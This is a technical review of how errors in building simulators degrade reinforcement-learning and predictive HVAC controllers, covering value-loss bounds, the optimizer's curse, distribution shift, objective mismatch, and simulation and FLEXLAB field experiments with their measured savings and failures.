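So far the comparison has been of one policy in two worlds. Training picks a policy in one world for use in the other. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the real building and $\hat\pi$ the best one in the simulator. Because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ in the simulator, its loss in the building satisfies

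$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \left(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\right)+\left(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\right)$$

The left bracket is the amount by which the simulator underrates the truly best policy, and the right bracket is the amount by which it overrates the one that training chose. In the evening-tariff rooms, the leaky simulator made the first error by underrating the policy of leaving the heating off until nine, and the other simulator made the second by overrating it.

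The simulation lemma bounds each bracket, so Lobel and Parr conclude that the loss is at most twice the bound for a single policy. At γ = 0.98, that is almost 20 out of 50. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a choice among a fixed set of options. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the best option gets the highest estimate whenever its true value exceeds every other option's by more than 2ε. When the gap is smaller, a worse option may get the highest estimate, but its true value is at most 2ε below the best.

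### The optimizer's curse

These limits cover the worst case, while *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) covers the average case. It shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so overestimates are more common among the chosen options than among all options.

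Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one with the highest true value. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

because $\tilde v_{i^*}$ is at least as large as $\tilde v_{i'}$, and $v_{i^*}$ is no larger than $v_{i'}$. The right-hand side is the estimation error of one fixed option, which averages zero. The overestimate on the left therefore averages zero or more. Nothing here requires the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

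Their size does depend on the distribution. Suppose a controller chooses among $n$ actions that are all equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The largest error is below $x\sigma$ only if all $n$ errors are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its mean is

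$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For 4 actions, say four fan speeds, this comes to 1.03σ. For 48 actions, such as the same four speeds combined with twelve supply temperatures, it is about 2.23σ by the approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) published in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

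Suppose 48 control schedules would each save 10 percent of a building's energy, and a simulator's estimates of those savings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 48 estimates will be about 21 percent. Choosing that schedule does no harm, since all the schedules are equally good, but the owner gets less than half of the predicted saving. With four schedules, the highest estimate would average about 15 percent.

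The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. By the same approximation, a search over a million options would inflate the best estimate by about 4.9σ, a little more than double the figure for 48. This slow growth is reassuring if the errors are normally distributed, but it doesn't protect against a gross fault, such as the valve that appeared to save energy by opening. The size of such a fault is unrelated to σ, and a more thorough search is more likely to find it.

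The effect also shrinks when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With gaps of one σ, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85σ to 0.54σ, and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. With gaps of two σ, the figures are 0.21σ and 92 percent. The original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22σ for gaps of one σ because of an error in its simulation.

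Errors that all options share do not bias the choice. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the winner is overestimated on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. In a building simulator, a mistake about the heat from office equipment affects most policies alike, while an error about open windows favours only the policies that open them. The relevant σ is therefore the spread of the errors that differ between policies, which can be much smaller than the simulator's total error.

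Longer training can average out the randomness in a training run, but it does not remove these errors, because a wrong wall conductivity stays the same in every simulated winter. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior belief. If comparable projects have saved about 10 percent, a forecast of 21 percent should be lowered considerably. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities this requires would come from, which is a fair objection for a building that has never had a learned controller.

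### Why accuracy on old data does not protect a new policy

An exact form of the simulation lemma makes it clear which errors count. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a University of Washington course on statistical RL, writes it as

$$Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat P)\,V^\pi$$

$Q^\pi$ is the real value of taking a given action and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $\hat Q^\pi$ is the simulated value. $P$ and $\hat P$ are the matrices of real and simulated transition probabilities, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix adds up how often the policy reaches each state and action in the simulator, with later visits discounted. $V^\pi$ is the real value of the states that follow.

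A simulator error therefore has no effect on a policy's value if the policy never reaches the states where the error occurs, or if the predicted next state is as valuable as the true one. A modest error can have a large effect if the policy encounters it at every step and the predicted and true next states differ in value.

Calibration averages the simulator's errors over the states and actions of the old controller, which a new policy may visit in different proportions. Suppose a simulator is perfect except when the heating is off on a cold day, where it puts half the probability on the wrong next state. The old controller was in that situation 1 percent of the time, so the average misplaced probability in its records is 0.5 percent. A new policy that saves energy by switching the heating off is in that situation 40 percent of the time, so its average is 20 percent, forty times as much,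 even though the simulator and its calibration score have not changed.

This is called distribution shift. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a bound that uses such an average over the states and actions that the new policy visits in the simulator. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* splits the error in a policy's value into two terms, one for the model's inaccuracy under the policy that collected the data and one for how far the new policy departs from that policy. Fitting the model more closely to the old records reduces only the inaccuracy term. A policy that improves on the old controller has to act differently, so its departure term cannot be zero.

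Nor is the shift random. Training moves the policy towards states with high simulated values, and those include the states that the simulator overrates.

One remedy is to collect data from a wide range of conditions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) contrasts RL with system identification, the engineering discipline of fitting models to experiments. System identification aims to cover all the states and actions that might matter, whereas data collected during RL cluster around the paths the current policy takes. Lambert and colleagues trained models on RL data from cartpole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, and the models fitted poorly on a grid covering the whole range of states.

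Kearns and Singh avoided the problem differently, with an algorithm that relies on its model only in "known" states, where it has tried every action many times. It replaces all other states with a single state that gives no reward and has no exit. A policy therefore cannot score well by entering unfamiliar states, and it can collect at least as much reward in reality as in this restricted model, apart from a small estimation error. Some robust training methods for simulators penalise unfamiliar states on the same principle. The original algorithm would be impractical in a building, because the number of trials it needs before a state counts as known grows with at least the fourth power of the horizon.

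### The best predictor need not give the best controller

Even with data from everywhere, standard calibration minimises prediction error, whereas the owner wants a controller that earns a high reward. Lambert and colleagues named this gap objective mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates it with a model that predicts video images. If the model has too little capacity to predict everything, it can lower its average error most reliably by predicting the background well, even if the task depends on a small moving object. Similarly, a building's tariff might have five expensive hours on each of 250 working days. Those hours make up 14 percent of the year, so a simulator can improve its yearly score by predicting the other 86 percent more accurately.

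Lambert and colleagues examined 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, using each model in a planning program that chose actions. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that predicted data from expert runs more accurately, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward.

They then searched for a bad model on purpose. Starting from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the reward while keeping the predictions as likely as before. The reward fell to 98, and the fit to validation data improved slightly. This shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary calibration produces them. The results for the ordinary models are better evidence that the mismatch arises without a deliberate search, though both tasks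 were simulated benchmarks. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that later research often found no correlation between predictive accuracy and the quality of the chosen actions.

One remedy is to fit the model most closely where the controller will operate. Lambert and colleagues tried this by giving more weight to data near the best trajectory, which reduced the amount of data needed for cartpole. This requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand, which is usually what the controller is supposed to find. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead train the model and the policy together on one objective, which also steers the policy away from states where the model's predictions look unrealistic.

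Conventional control has the same problem. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through a textbook example by Åström and Murray. Two models respond almost identically for six seconds after the input is switched on, but one of them has two extra delays of a fortieth of a second. Under strong feedback, the model without the delays settles and the other becomes unstable, because its controller keeps reacting to slightly outdated readings. At a fifth of that feedback strength, the model with the delays is stable too. Without feedback, a third model runs away while the first settles, yet under the original strong feedback the two behave nearly alike.

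### One room, several tasks

The RC model of a single room can show why a model error matters for some control tasks and not others. The room has a heat capacity of 20 megajoules per degree, and it is 0 °C outside, with no sun and nobody inside. The real room loses 200 watts for every degree of difference from the outdoors, but the simulator uses 140, which is 30 percent too low.

| Task, starting at 21 °C | Simulator | Real room |
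|---|---|---|
| Hold 21 °C with a thermostat | 21 °C, using 2.94 kW | 21 °C, using 4.2 kW |
| Heat at a fixed 2.94 kW | stays at 21 °C | settles at 14.7 °C |
| Three hours without heating | 19.5 °C | 18.9 °C |
| Four hours without heating | 19.0 °C | 18.2 °C |
| Five hours without heating | 18.5 °C | 17.5 °C |

A thermostat works without an estimate of the heat loss. It adds power when the room cools, and the room returns to 21 °C as long as the thermostat also corrects small lasting errors and the heater can deliver 4.2 kilowatts. The simulator's prediction of room temperature is therefore still right, although its predicted energy bill is wrong.

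A fixed-power schedule has no such correction. In the simulator, 2.94 kilowatts exactly replaces the heat lost at 21 °C. In the real room, it balances the losses only at 2,940 / 200 = 14.7 °C. The room cools slowly and is still at 17.4 °C after a day, so a short trial might not reveal how bad the schedule is.

Many learned policies lie between the two. If a policy supplies 2.94 kilowatts plus another kilowatt for each degree below 21 °C, the real room settles at just under 20 °C. If it adds only 200 watts per degree, the room settles at 17.9 °C. Training in this simulator does little to teach the stronger response, because the simulated room stays at 21 °C without it. This is a reason to have the learned controller choose the setpoint and a local loop control the power.

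Suppose that electricity is expensive for a while and the room must not fall below 18.5 °C. Without heating, the temperature decays as in the evening-tariff rooms, here with a time constant of 40 hours in the simulator and 28 in reality. If a cautious engineer switches the heating off for three hours, the real room stays within the limit despite the simulator's error. A four-hour pause looks safe in the simulator, at 19.0 °C, but takes the real room below the limit, to 18.2 °C. Training for the lowest bill would extend the pause to about five hours, when the simulated room reaches 18.5 °C, because every extra minute without heating saves money. The real room would then be at 17.5 °C, because the optimisation would have used up the simulator's whole safety margin, part of which did not exist in the real room.

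A policy that observes the temperature could restart the heating after three and a half hours, when the real room cools past 18.5 °C. The occupants would stay comfortable, but the controller would have to buy heat at the price it had planned to avoid.

The simulator's error is larger when the room is warmed up again. After the four-hour pause, a 5-kilowatt heater would bring the simulated room back to 21 °C in about five hours, but the real room would need almost fifteen. Only the power left over after heat losses raises the temperature, and near 21 °C that surplus is 2.06 kilowatts in the simulator and 0.8 kilowatts in the real room.

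Whether calibration catches the faulty heat loss depends on what the engineers compare. If they run the simulator with its thermostat on and check only the room temperature, the real and simulated rooms are both at 21 °C and they won't see the error. If they also compared electricity use, they would find that the simulated room uses 30 percent too little, far outside the limits of Guideline 14.

Different calibration errors affect different tasks. A simulator with the correct heat loss but a heat capacity 43 percent too high would get the fixed schedule and the energy bill right, but its time constant would still be 40 hours, so its prediction for the four-hour pause would be just as wrong. If the heat loss and the heat capacity were both 30 percent too low, the time constant would be correct and the simulator would predict every pause correctly, but its fixed schedule would still leave the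 room at 14.7 °C.

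## Simulation experiments that train on one building model and test on another

When a learned controller performs poorly in a real building, the cause is hard to identify. The weather may have been unusual, a sensor may have drifted, and the simulator is probably wrong in several places at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the building with a second, more detailed simulator, called the test building. They train a policy in a simpler model and then run it in the test building. Because they can run both models with the same weather and actions, they can measure how large the training model's error is and where it occurs.

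Researchers can also train a second agent in the test building, for as many simulated years as it needs. That agent trains without model error, so the difference in performance between the two agents estimates how much the error worsens control. Running a rule-based controller in the same building shows whether the policy trained on the wrong model still outperforms simple rules.

The test building in these experiments is also simulated, which is an obvious weakness. Unless the researchers program in faults and disturbances, its sensors are exact, its fans run at the commanded speed and nobody props a door open. The two models may also share a mistake, such as a missing air leak, which the test cannot reveal. So a policy that passes may still fail in a real building. Much of the evidence still has to come from simulation, because few learned controllers are tried in real buildings. Haghighat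 Damavandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 11 percent of the studies of RL for building control had applied it in a real building.

### One room and fifty fan speeds

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, ran the most direct experiment of this kind. Their test building, a Modelica model, is a single room of 6 by 8 metres with heavy walls, two large south-facing windows and Chicago weather. It needs only cooling. The air arrives at 14 °C, and every 15 minutes the controller picks one of 50 fan speeds. The reward is

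$$R_t = -\left(100\,p_t P_t\,\Delta t + \epsilon_t^2 + 10\,\Delta u_t^2\right)$$

where $p_t P_t\,\Delta t$ is the cost of electricity in dollars, $\epsilon_t$ the temperature violation in degrees and $\Delta u_t$ the change in fan speed. With these weights, letting the room get one degree too warm for one step costs as much as one cent of electricity.

The team trained agents in three simpler models of the room. The first was an RC model with three resistances and two heat capacities (3R2C), fitted to one week of data from the test building. The other two learned to predict the room's temperature from data, one with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and one with a neural network. All three calculated the cooling system's power with the same formula, which had a CV(RMSE) of 1.5 percent, so nearly all of the model error was in the room temperature.

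The policy trained in the first LightGBM model exploited an error in the simulator. The model was trained on a month of data: one week with the cooling off, one week in which the fan speed climbed repeatedly from zero to full, and two weeks of random speeds. On a test day, its root mean square error was only 0.94 °C. For a room at 24 °C, that is a CV(RMSE) of about 4 percent, far below the 30 percent limit in Guideline 14. But at low fan speeds, the model predicted temperatures that were too low. The policy therefore turned the fan down, which saved electricity while the simulated room stayed below its upper temperature limit. In the test building, the room became very hot.

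One likely cause is that both learned models received the outdoor temperature, the sunlight, the hour and the fan's air flow, but not the room's own previous temperature. In the random data, the fan is usually slow only soon after it has been fast, when the heavy walls are still cool. A model without the earlier temperature would therefore associate a slow fan with a cool room. That prediction is about right for a quarter of an hour but badly wrong for a policy that keeps the fan slow all afternoon. Daytime fan speeds were also random on the test day, so it contained few long slow spells to expose the fault.

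Guo and colleagues extended the data to three months, one for each kind of fan signal, and trained the learned models again. This time they tested how all three models responded to random fan speeds and to a repeated sweep from zero to full speed, over a week. These were the errors in room temperature:

| | 3R2C | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, random speeds | 2.18 °C | 1.56 °C | 2.61 °C |
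| Mean error, sweep | 2.36 °C | 1.59 °C | 2.56 °C |
| Largest error, random speeds | 5.66 °C | 14.69 °C | 25.35 °C |
| Largest error, sweep | 5.72 °C | 16.29 °C | 23.61 °C |

LightGBM had the smallest mean error, but its largest error was almost three times that of the RC model. Both learned models still made their worst predictions at low fan speeds.

### What the scores cover

The team trained agents in each model with six random seeds and scored them over one week in the test building. The rule-based controller kept the room at 24 °C when occupied and 30 °C otherwise.

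| Controller | Electricity cost | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Final score, best seed | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | $7.16 | 2.0 | −747 | −747 | −747 |
| Trained in the test building | $5.27 | 12.0 | −564 | −526 | −557 |
| Trained in 3R2C | $5.98 | 8.9 | −692 | −638 | −754 |
| Trained in LightGBM | $5.63 | 12.3 | −640 | −582 | −1,747 |
| Trained in the neural network | $5.65 | 12.1 | −662 | −638 | −1,378 |

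With the best seed, the agents trained on the three simpler models finished 7.4 percent (3R2C), 14.4 percent (LightGBM) and 11.4 percent (neural network) better than the rules. The agent trained in the test building finished 24.5 percent better. Guo and colleagues instead compare the three final scores with 29.5 percent for that agent, which matches its best score at any point in training. The other agents' best scores during training were 14.6, 22.1 and 14.6 percent better than the rules. Judged by final scores, model error removed about 40 to 70 percent of the available improvement, even with the best seed.

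The average scores are much worse, but they cover test-building scores during training for all six seeds, so they include half-trained policies. A slow start is still unlikely to explain an average of −1,747, because the agent trained in the test building also started out untrained and averaged −557. The averages don't show whether one disastrous seed or several mediocre ones lowered the figure.

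The LightGBM agent also trained for only 200 rounds, against 300 for the other two, because its score in the test building fluctuated after that. Its score in the LightGBM model had converged by then, so an engineer with only the training model would have seen nothing wrong and could easily have installed one of the bad versions. That engineer also could not have known which of the six seeds was best, since the ranking comes from the test building. The gains of 7.4, 14.4 and 11.4 percent are what a team could get if it tried all six policies in the real building first.

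The extra discomfort is mostly a result of the reward, which penalizes discomfort by only one cent per degree and step. All the learned controllers, including the one with no model error, allowed four to six times as many degree-hours of discomfort as the rules did. Model error had a clearer effect on the week's largest departure from the temperature limits, which was 0.96 °C for the agent trained in the test building and 1.71 to 2.55 °C for the other three.

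### Why the model with the larger mean error gave the steadier controller

The RC model had a larger mean error than LightGBM, but the agents trained on it averaged −754, about the same as the rules, and varied much less between seeds. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the RC model responds reasonably well to every fan speed, whereas the learned models are very wrong at some speeds.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose one model is exact at 48 of the 50 fan speeds but 15 °C too cold at the two slowest, for a mean error of 0.6 °C. Another model is 2 °C too warm at every speed, so its mean error is more than three times as large. A policy trained in the second model would cool the room too much and waste some electricity, but the model still correctly predicts how much a faster fan cools the room. In the first model, the two slowest speeds seem to cool the room for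 almost no money, and training rewards every step towards them. How heavily a policy relies on those two speeds can depend on chance, which would make the results vary between seeds.

The data fit this explanation only partly. The neural network had the largest errors, up to 25 °C, but its agents scored better on average than the LightGBM agents. The results show that the model with the lowest mean error does not always give the most reliable controller, but three models are too few to say which measure of error best predicts the outcome.

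The experiment also gave the models better data than a real project would, because few building owners would let a team run the fan at random for a month.

### Models that miss the effect of heating

*Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of model fitted to three years of measurements from two bedrooms and a living room in an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Each model predicted the temperatures three days ahead on more than 750 stretches of data. The average error was 1.27 °C for a recurrent neural network and 1.79 °C for a simple linear model built from the physics.

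The team then gave the network three versions of the same period. One bedroom got the heating it had actually received in March 2021 in the first version, the same amount of cooling in the second, and neither in the third. The three predictions were almost indistinguishable, and the network sometimes predicted a colder bedroom with heating than with cooling.

A common remedy is to add a training penalty for every response in the wrong direction. Di Natale and colleagues tried a heavy penalty and checked more than two million of the network's responses to heating, cooling and outdoor temperature. The share in the wrong direction had not changed. The responses had only become smaller, which also lowers the penalty, and the network was even less useful for choosing an action. Building the right direction into the network's structure did work, and it slightly improved accuracy.

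Other kinds of models shared this fault with the neural networks. A conventional statistical model, with an average error of 1.35 °C, had a negative coefficient for heating in one room, so that more heat meant a lower temperature. In the linear physical model, heating had the right sign but hardly any effect. The likely cause is the data. Several controllers had run the apartment over the three years, but all of them aimed to keep it comfortable and reacted to the weather in much the same way. The apartment also has windows along its whole east side, so the sun has a strong influence. Sunlight and outdoor temperature were therefore enough to predict both what the controller would do and how warm the rooms would be. Di Natale and colleagues only suspect this explanation, but it agrees with the algebra of the room held at a constant temperature, where the records contain no information about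 the heat capacity.

They did not train a controller in the faulty models, so the best evidence of the consequences is still the discomfort Jiang and Dong reported in their simulated house.

The chiller-plant networks of Luo and colleagues, whose predictions did not depend on the actions, had a milder version of the same fault. To detect it, the team wrote tests like those programmers write for code. Each test changed one action at a recorded moment, kept everything else the same, and compared the predicted change with the one expected from the records and by experienced engineers. For instance, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a cooling load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The predictions of early networks did not change at all with the number of chillers. The team combined the results for a few dozen such relationships into one score, which became the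 main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new network.

To repair the networks, Luo and colleagues cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, keeping the actions and the few other quantities that mattered most. The networks then responded to the actions much more sensibly, but their squared prediction error sometimes rose, which the team accepted. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affects energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. To fix this, the team discarded all the data from the old controller and trained only on data from its own exploring controller, roughly a tenth as much.

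In two live trials of three months each, the resulting controller used 9 and 13 percent less energy than the existing one. The trials were too short to compare different versions of the networks, so nobody knows how much each repair contributed.

### A good fit and no usable agent

A faulty model can also prevent training from producing a usable policy. Wang and Lin (2023), in *MF^2*, built two training environments from the records of a well-insulated, mostly empty test house in Beijing. Both predicted bedroom temperatures with a root mean square error of about 0.3 °C or less and an $R^2$ of about 0.99, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 99 percent of the variation. The first environment covered the heat pump both on and off, and neither of the two RL methods tested learned a usable policy in it. In the second, which covered only the hours with the heat pump running, one method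 learned a policy that saved 10 percent and the other failed again.

The $R^2$ of 0.99 does not show that the model can predict the effect of a new setpoint. The house's database did not contain the temperature setpoints, which the agent was supposed to control, so Wang and Lin used the temperature of the air returning from the rooms instead. That air is close to room temperature whatever the setpoint is, so it predicts room temperature very well. This substitution can't fully explain the failures, because one policy still learned something useful from it. The two methods' different results in the second environment also show that the choice of RL algorithm can matter as much as the model.

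*Counter-Dyna* (2026) is a counterexample. Its learned building model was also less accurate for sequences of actions that were not in its data, but agents trained with it performed well after 5 or 10 weeks of experience, compared with 10 or 50 weeks for agents that learned without a model. They also coped with weather that was not in their training. Two features probably helped. The model captured the building's general behaviour even for unfamiliar actions, so its errors were moderate. The agent also alternated between the learned model and the building (itself simulated). When a policy moves towards situations that the model predicts badly, the next period in the building provides data about those situations. The agents of Guo and colleagues received no such data because they learned only from the simpler models.

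### Six thousand buildings

Guo and colleagues tested three models of one room. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) makes much larger experiments possible, with a suite of 6,000 EnergyPlus environments, a thousand for each of six building types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices. The commercial buildings differ in size, windows, insulation, air leakage and climate. The houses follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock.

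In the most relevant experiment, agents had to hold a constant temperature in 100 test houses over 90 winter days, with no penalty for energy use. Some agents were specialists, each trained in the house where it would be tested. Another agent switched to a different house after every simulated winter of training and never trained in any of the test houses. A final agent trained the same way but also received a few facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

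The specialists consistently did best, by a wide margin. Knowing the facts about the house helped the third agent, but it still did worse than the specialists. Both agents without access to the test houses kept most of them near the target temperature, but the transfer failed in a long tail of houses. Reporting only the median or testing in only one or two houses would hide that tail.

These differences are larger than ordinary calibration error, since a calibrated simulator at least represents the right house. Taboga and colleagues don't trace the failures to particular causes, so they could come from exploited errors or simply from houses unlike those in training. Exploitation is somewhat less likely here than in the fan experiment, because the agents gained nothing by saving energy.

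The suite also shows that RL can perform poorly even without model error. Taboga and colleagues trained agents in eight buildings of each type and tested them in the same buildings. They compared each agent's total penalty with that of a conventional controller tuned on the test buildings. For the houses in winter, with a constant target and no energy penalty, the agents' median penalty was 0.09 times that of the conventional controller. In summer it was 3.23 times that of the conventional controller, and none of the eight agents did better than that controller. The median agent beat the conventional controller in only 15 of the 48 combinations of building type, season and task. If a learned controller does worse than the controller it replaced in a real building, simulator error may therefore not be the cause.

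A policy can also turn the equipment off without exploiting a simulator error. When Taboga and colleagues raised the weight on energy to ten times its standard value, agents in the small office switched the HVAC off in the same simulator they had trained in. In the medium office, the same weight hardly changed the temperatures. The fan experiment is different because it included a comparison agent that had the same reward but was trained in the test building, and that agent kept the room within a degree of its limits.

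### Predictive control with a wrong model

Model predictive control (MPC) can also exploit model errors, as it did in Jiang and Dong's house. But it makes each new plan from the latest measured temperature, so the plan accounts for a room that is warmer than predicted. A trained policy also receives the measured temperature, but its response was learned in the wrong model and stays fixed.

*Experimental Demonstration of Frequency Regulation by Commercial Buildings* (2016) reports a test of this correction in a real building. One level of the controller scheduled the air flow and fan power, and a second level revised the schedule. On 17 November, with an old and inaccurate model, the second level cooled much less at night and more during the day than the first had scheduled. On 20 November, with a better model, the two schedules were similar and the room stayed much closer to its comfort zone.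 So replanning reduced the effect of the model error without removing it, although other differences between the two days may also explain the results.

How much accuracy MPC needs depends on the task. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a controller that saved energy over 24 days in a home, even though its model missed the peaks in electricity use. The study concludes that reasonably good predictions of the next temperature and the general course of the load are enough, unless the controller has to limit peak demand or keep power below a target, or the building stores a lot of heat. The team later recalibrated the model. The new version predicted the electrical peaks much better, but its error in the cooling rate was slightly larger, at 4.2 kilowatts. Selecting a version by cooling-rate error alone would therefore have favored the one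 that missed the peaks.

Wrong forecasts also degrade MPC's performance, even with a perfect model of the building. *ThermalSim* (2017) raised the error in a simulated building's occupancy forecast from 5 to 20 percent, testing fifteen different wrong forecasts for each day and error level. Performance fell steadily as the error grew, though a given wrong forecast did not always waste energy or make anyone uncomfortable. *Real-time optimal control of HVAC systems* applies a similar test to single decisions, varying the model's accuracy and counting how often a setting chosen to save power would increase power use instead.

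*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues, 2018) gives the sharpest contrast between the two approaches. Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues simulated a house with a heat pump over five months and measured how much three controllers saved compared with simple rules. At a flat electricity price, MPC with a perfect model cut the heating cost by 8.8 percent. An agent that learned a model of the house and planned with it saved 7.2 percent, and an agent that learned a policy without a model saved 6.4 percent. When electricity was cheaper at night, the planning agent's saving came within 0.1 percentage points of that of MPC with a perfect model. The planning agent's model was almost exact after about 20 days of data.

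Then the team switched on a backup controller that overrode the agent whenever the room left its comfort range. Near the limits, the heat pump no longer followed the agent's commands, and the learned model never captured this effect. The planning agent kept issuing wrong commands for the rest of the simulation and left the backup controller to regulate the temperature. The agent without a model learned a good policy under the same conditions.

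The successful agent had learned in the test house itself, overrides included, so simulator error didn't affect it, and its success doesn't show that RL tolerates a wrong simulator better than MPC does. A fair comparison would give an RL agent and a predictive controller the same faulty model and run both in the same test building, which none of these experiments did. An agent that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe comes closer. It trained on a simple RC model of a real building and, in simulation, matched an ideal predictive controller on temperature while using 29 percent more energy. Because the comparison was with an ideal controller, the 29 percent may include shortcomings of the training as well as errors of the model.

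## Field tests in which the controller misbehaved

FLEXLAB, a test building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is more realistic than a simulation but less realistic than an occupied office. The weather, fans, chiller and boiler are real, but the occupants are heated mannequins on a timetable, so nobody opens a window or touches the thermostat. The building also has pairs of identical rooms, called cells, so researchers can run a learned controller in one cell and a rule-based controller next door, in the same weather.

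Even with that comparison, the cause of a bad action is hard to establish. A simulator error can produce a policy that suits the simulated building but not the real one, allow the policy to exploit the error during training, or leave it untrained for conditions it meets after deployment. But the cause may also be the reward, a sensor, or randomness in training.

### Heating at the peak price

*Controlling distributed energy resources via deep reinforcement learning for load flexibility* (Touzani, Prakash and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of an agent in FLEXLAB that ran for about three weeks in July and August 2020. Each cell had 57 square metres of floor, a large south-facing window, six desks with computers, solar panels and a 7.2-kilowatt-hour battery. The agent controlled the supply air and the battery and had to keep the room between 21 and 24 °C at the lowest cost, as in the test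 by Prakash and colleagues, which was part of the same project.

The team trained the agent in an EnergyPlus model of the cells, connected to Modelica models of the battery and the solar panels. With values from the design documents alone, the model predicted room temperature with a CV(RMSE) of about 11 percent. Adjusting the insulation, the air leakage and the heat stored inside the room reduced that to 2.8 percent for one cell and 2.1 percent for the other. The CV(RMSE) for fan power was 7 and 8 percent. All of these values are well within the hourly limit of Guideline 14. The team left the chiller and boiler at default values because they serve both cells through a shared water loop with storage, and the team could not separate each cell's share.

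Connecting the agent to the building exposed further errors. Some inputs came from the wrong sensor or in the wrong units, which the team fixed immediately. The model also had the wrong fan power for cooling, so the team corrected it and retrained the agent. The real battery did not charge and discharge at the commanded rate, and its behaviour was too erratic to model well, so this error remained when the agent was tested.

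In one of the three tests, electricity cost $0.13 per kilowatt-hour for most of the day and $1.33 from 4 to 9 pm. As its designers had hoped, the agent cooled the room in advance between 2 and 4 pm, used no chilled water during the expensive hours and ran the house load from the battery. But it also caused heating during those hours, even though it was August and the room already tended to be too warm.

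To find out why, Touzani and colleagues ran the trained agent in its training simulator again, using the weather, occupancy and equipment loads from the real test days. During the expensive hours, the agent chose supply air temperatures and flows similar to those it had chosen in FLEXLAB. These setpoints required almost no heating in the simulator, but in the real cell they had turned the heating on.

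Both runs used the same agent, so the random seed cannot account for the difference. The agent also issued much the same commands in both, so the difference did not come from how it handled the real readings. The equipment responded differently to those commands. Touzani and colleagues suspect that their model simplified FLEXLAB's control sequences, the local rules that turn a setpoint into valve and damper positions. They also concluded that their calibration data had not covered the conditions of the test.

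They call the simulator error a hypothesis, but the replay is good evidence for it. The replay is weaker evidence about which part of the simulator was wrong, because nobody reran it with corrected control sequences. The default boiler values are unlikely to be the cause. A wrong efficiency would change how much energy the boiler needs to produce a given amount of heat, but it would not explain the difference between almost no heat and a lot of heat.

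It is less clear whether the agent exploited the error. Its training score left out heating that its setpoints would cause in the real cell, so part of the score was undeserved. But the setpoints did idle the simulated system, and idling is a good plan at 1.33 dollars. If several combinations of setpoints idled the simulated system, training would not have favored any of them, and the agent may have ended up by chance with one that starts the real heating. Retraining several agents in a corrected simulator would settle this. If they scored nearly as well without the heating, the first agent had little to gain from the error. The present evidence shows only that the policy suited the simulated equipment and was wrong for the real equipment.

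In another test, the team noticed needless heating early in the morning and suspects a similar error. The team describes no replay for that test, so the cause is less certain.

### The savings in the same tests

The agent that heated at the wrong time still saved money:

| Test | Price per kilowatt-hour | Cost saving | Discomfort under rules (degree-hours a day) | Discomfort under the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
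| Constant price | 13 cents | 0.6% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| High evening price | 13 cents, 1.33 dollars from 4 to 9 pm | 29.4% | 4.92 | 3.68 |
| Three price levels | 11, 13 and 16 cents | 39.6% | 2.48 | 1.27 |

The 29.4 percent may be too high. Touzani and colleagues also give average daily costs for that test, $3.13 under the rules and $2.46 under the agent, a saving of 21 percent. Multiplying average demand in each period by its price also gives 21 percent.

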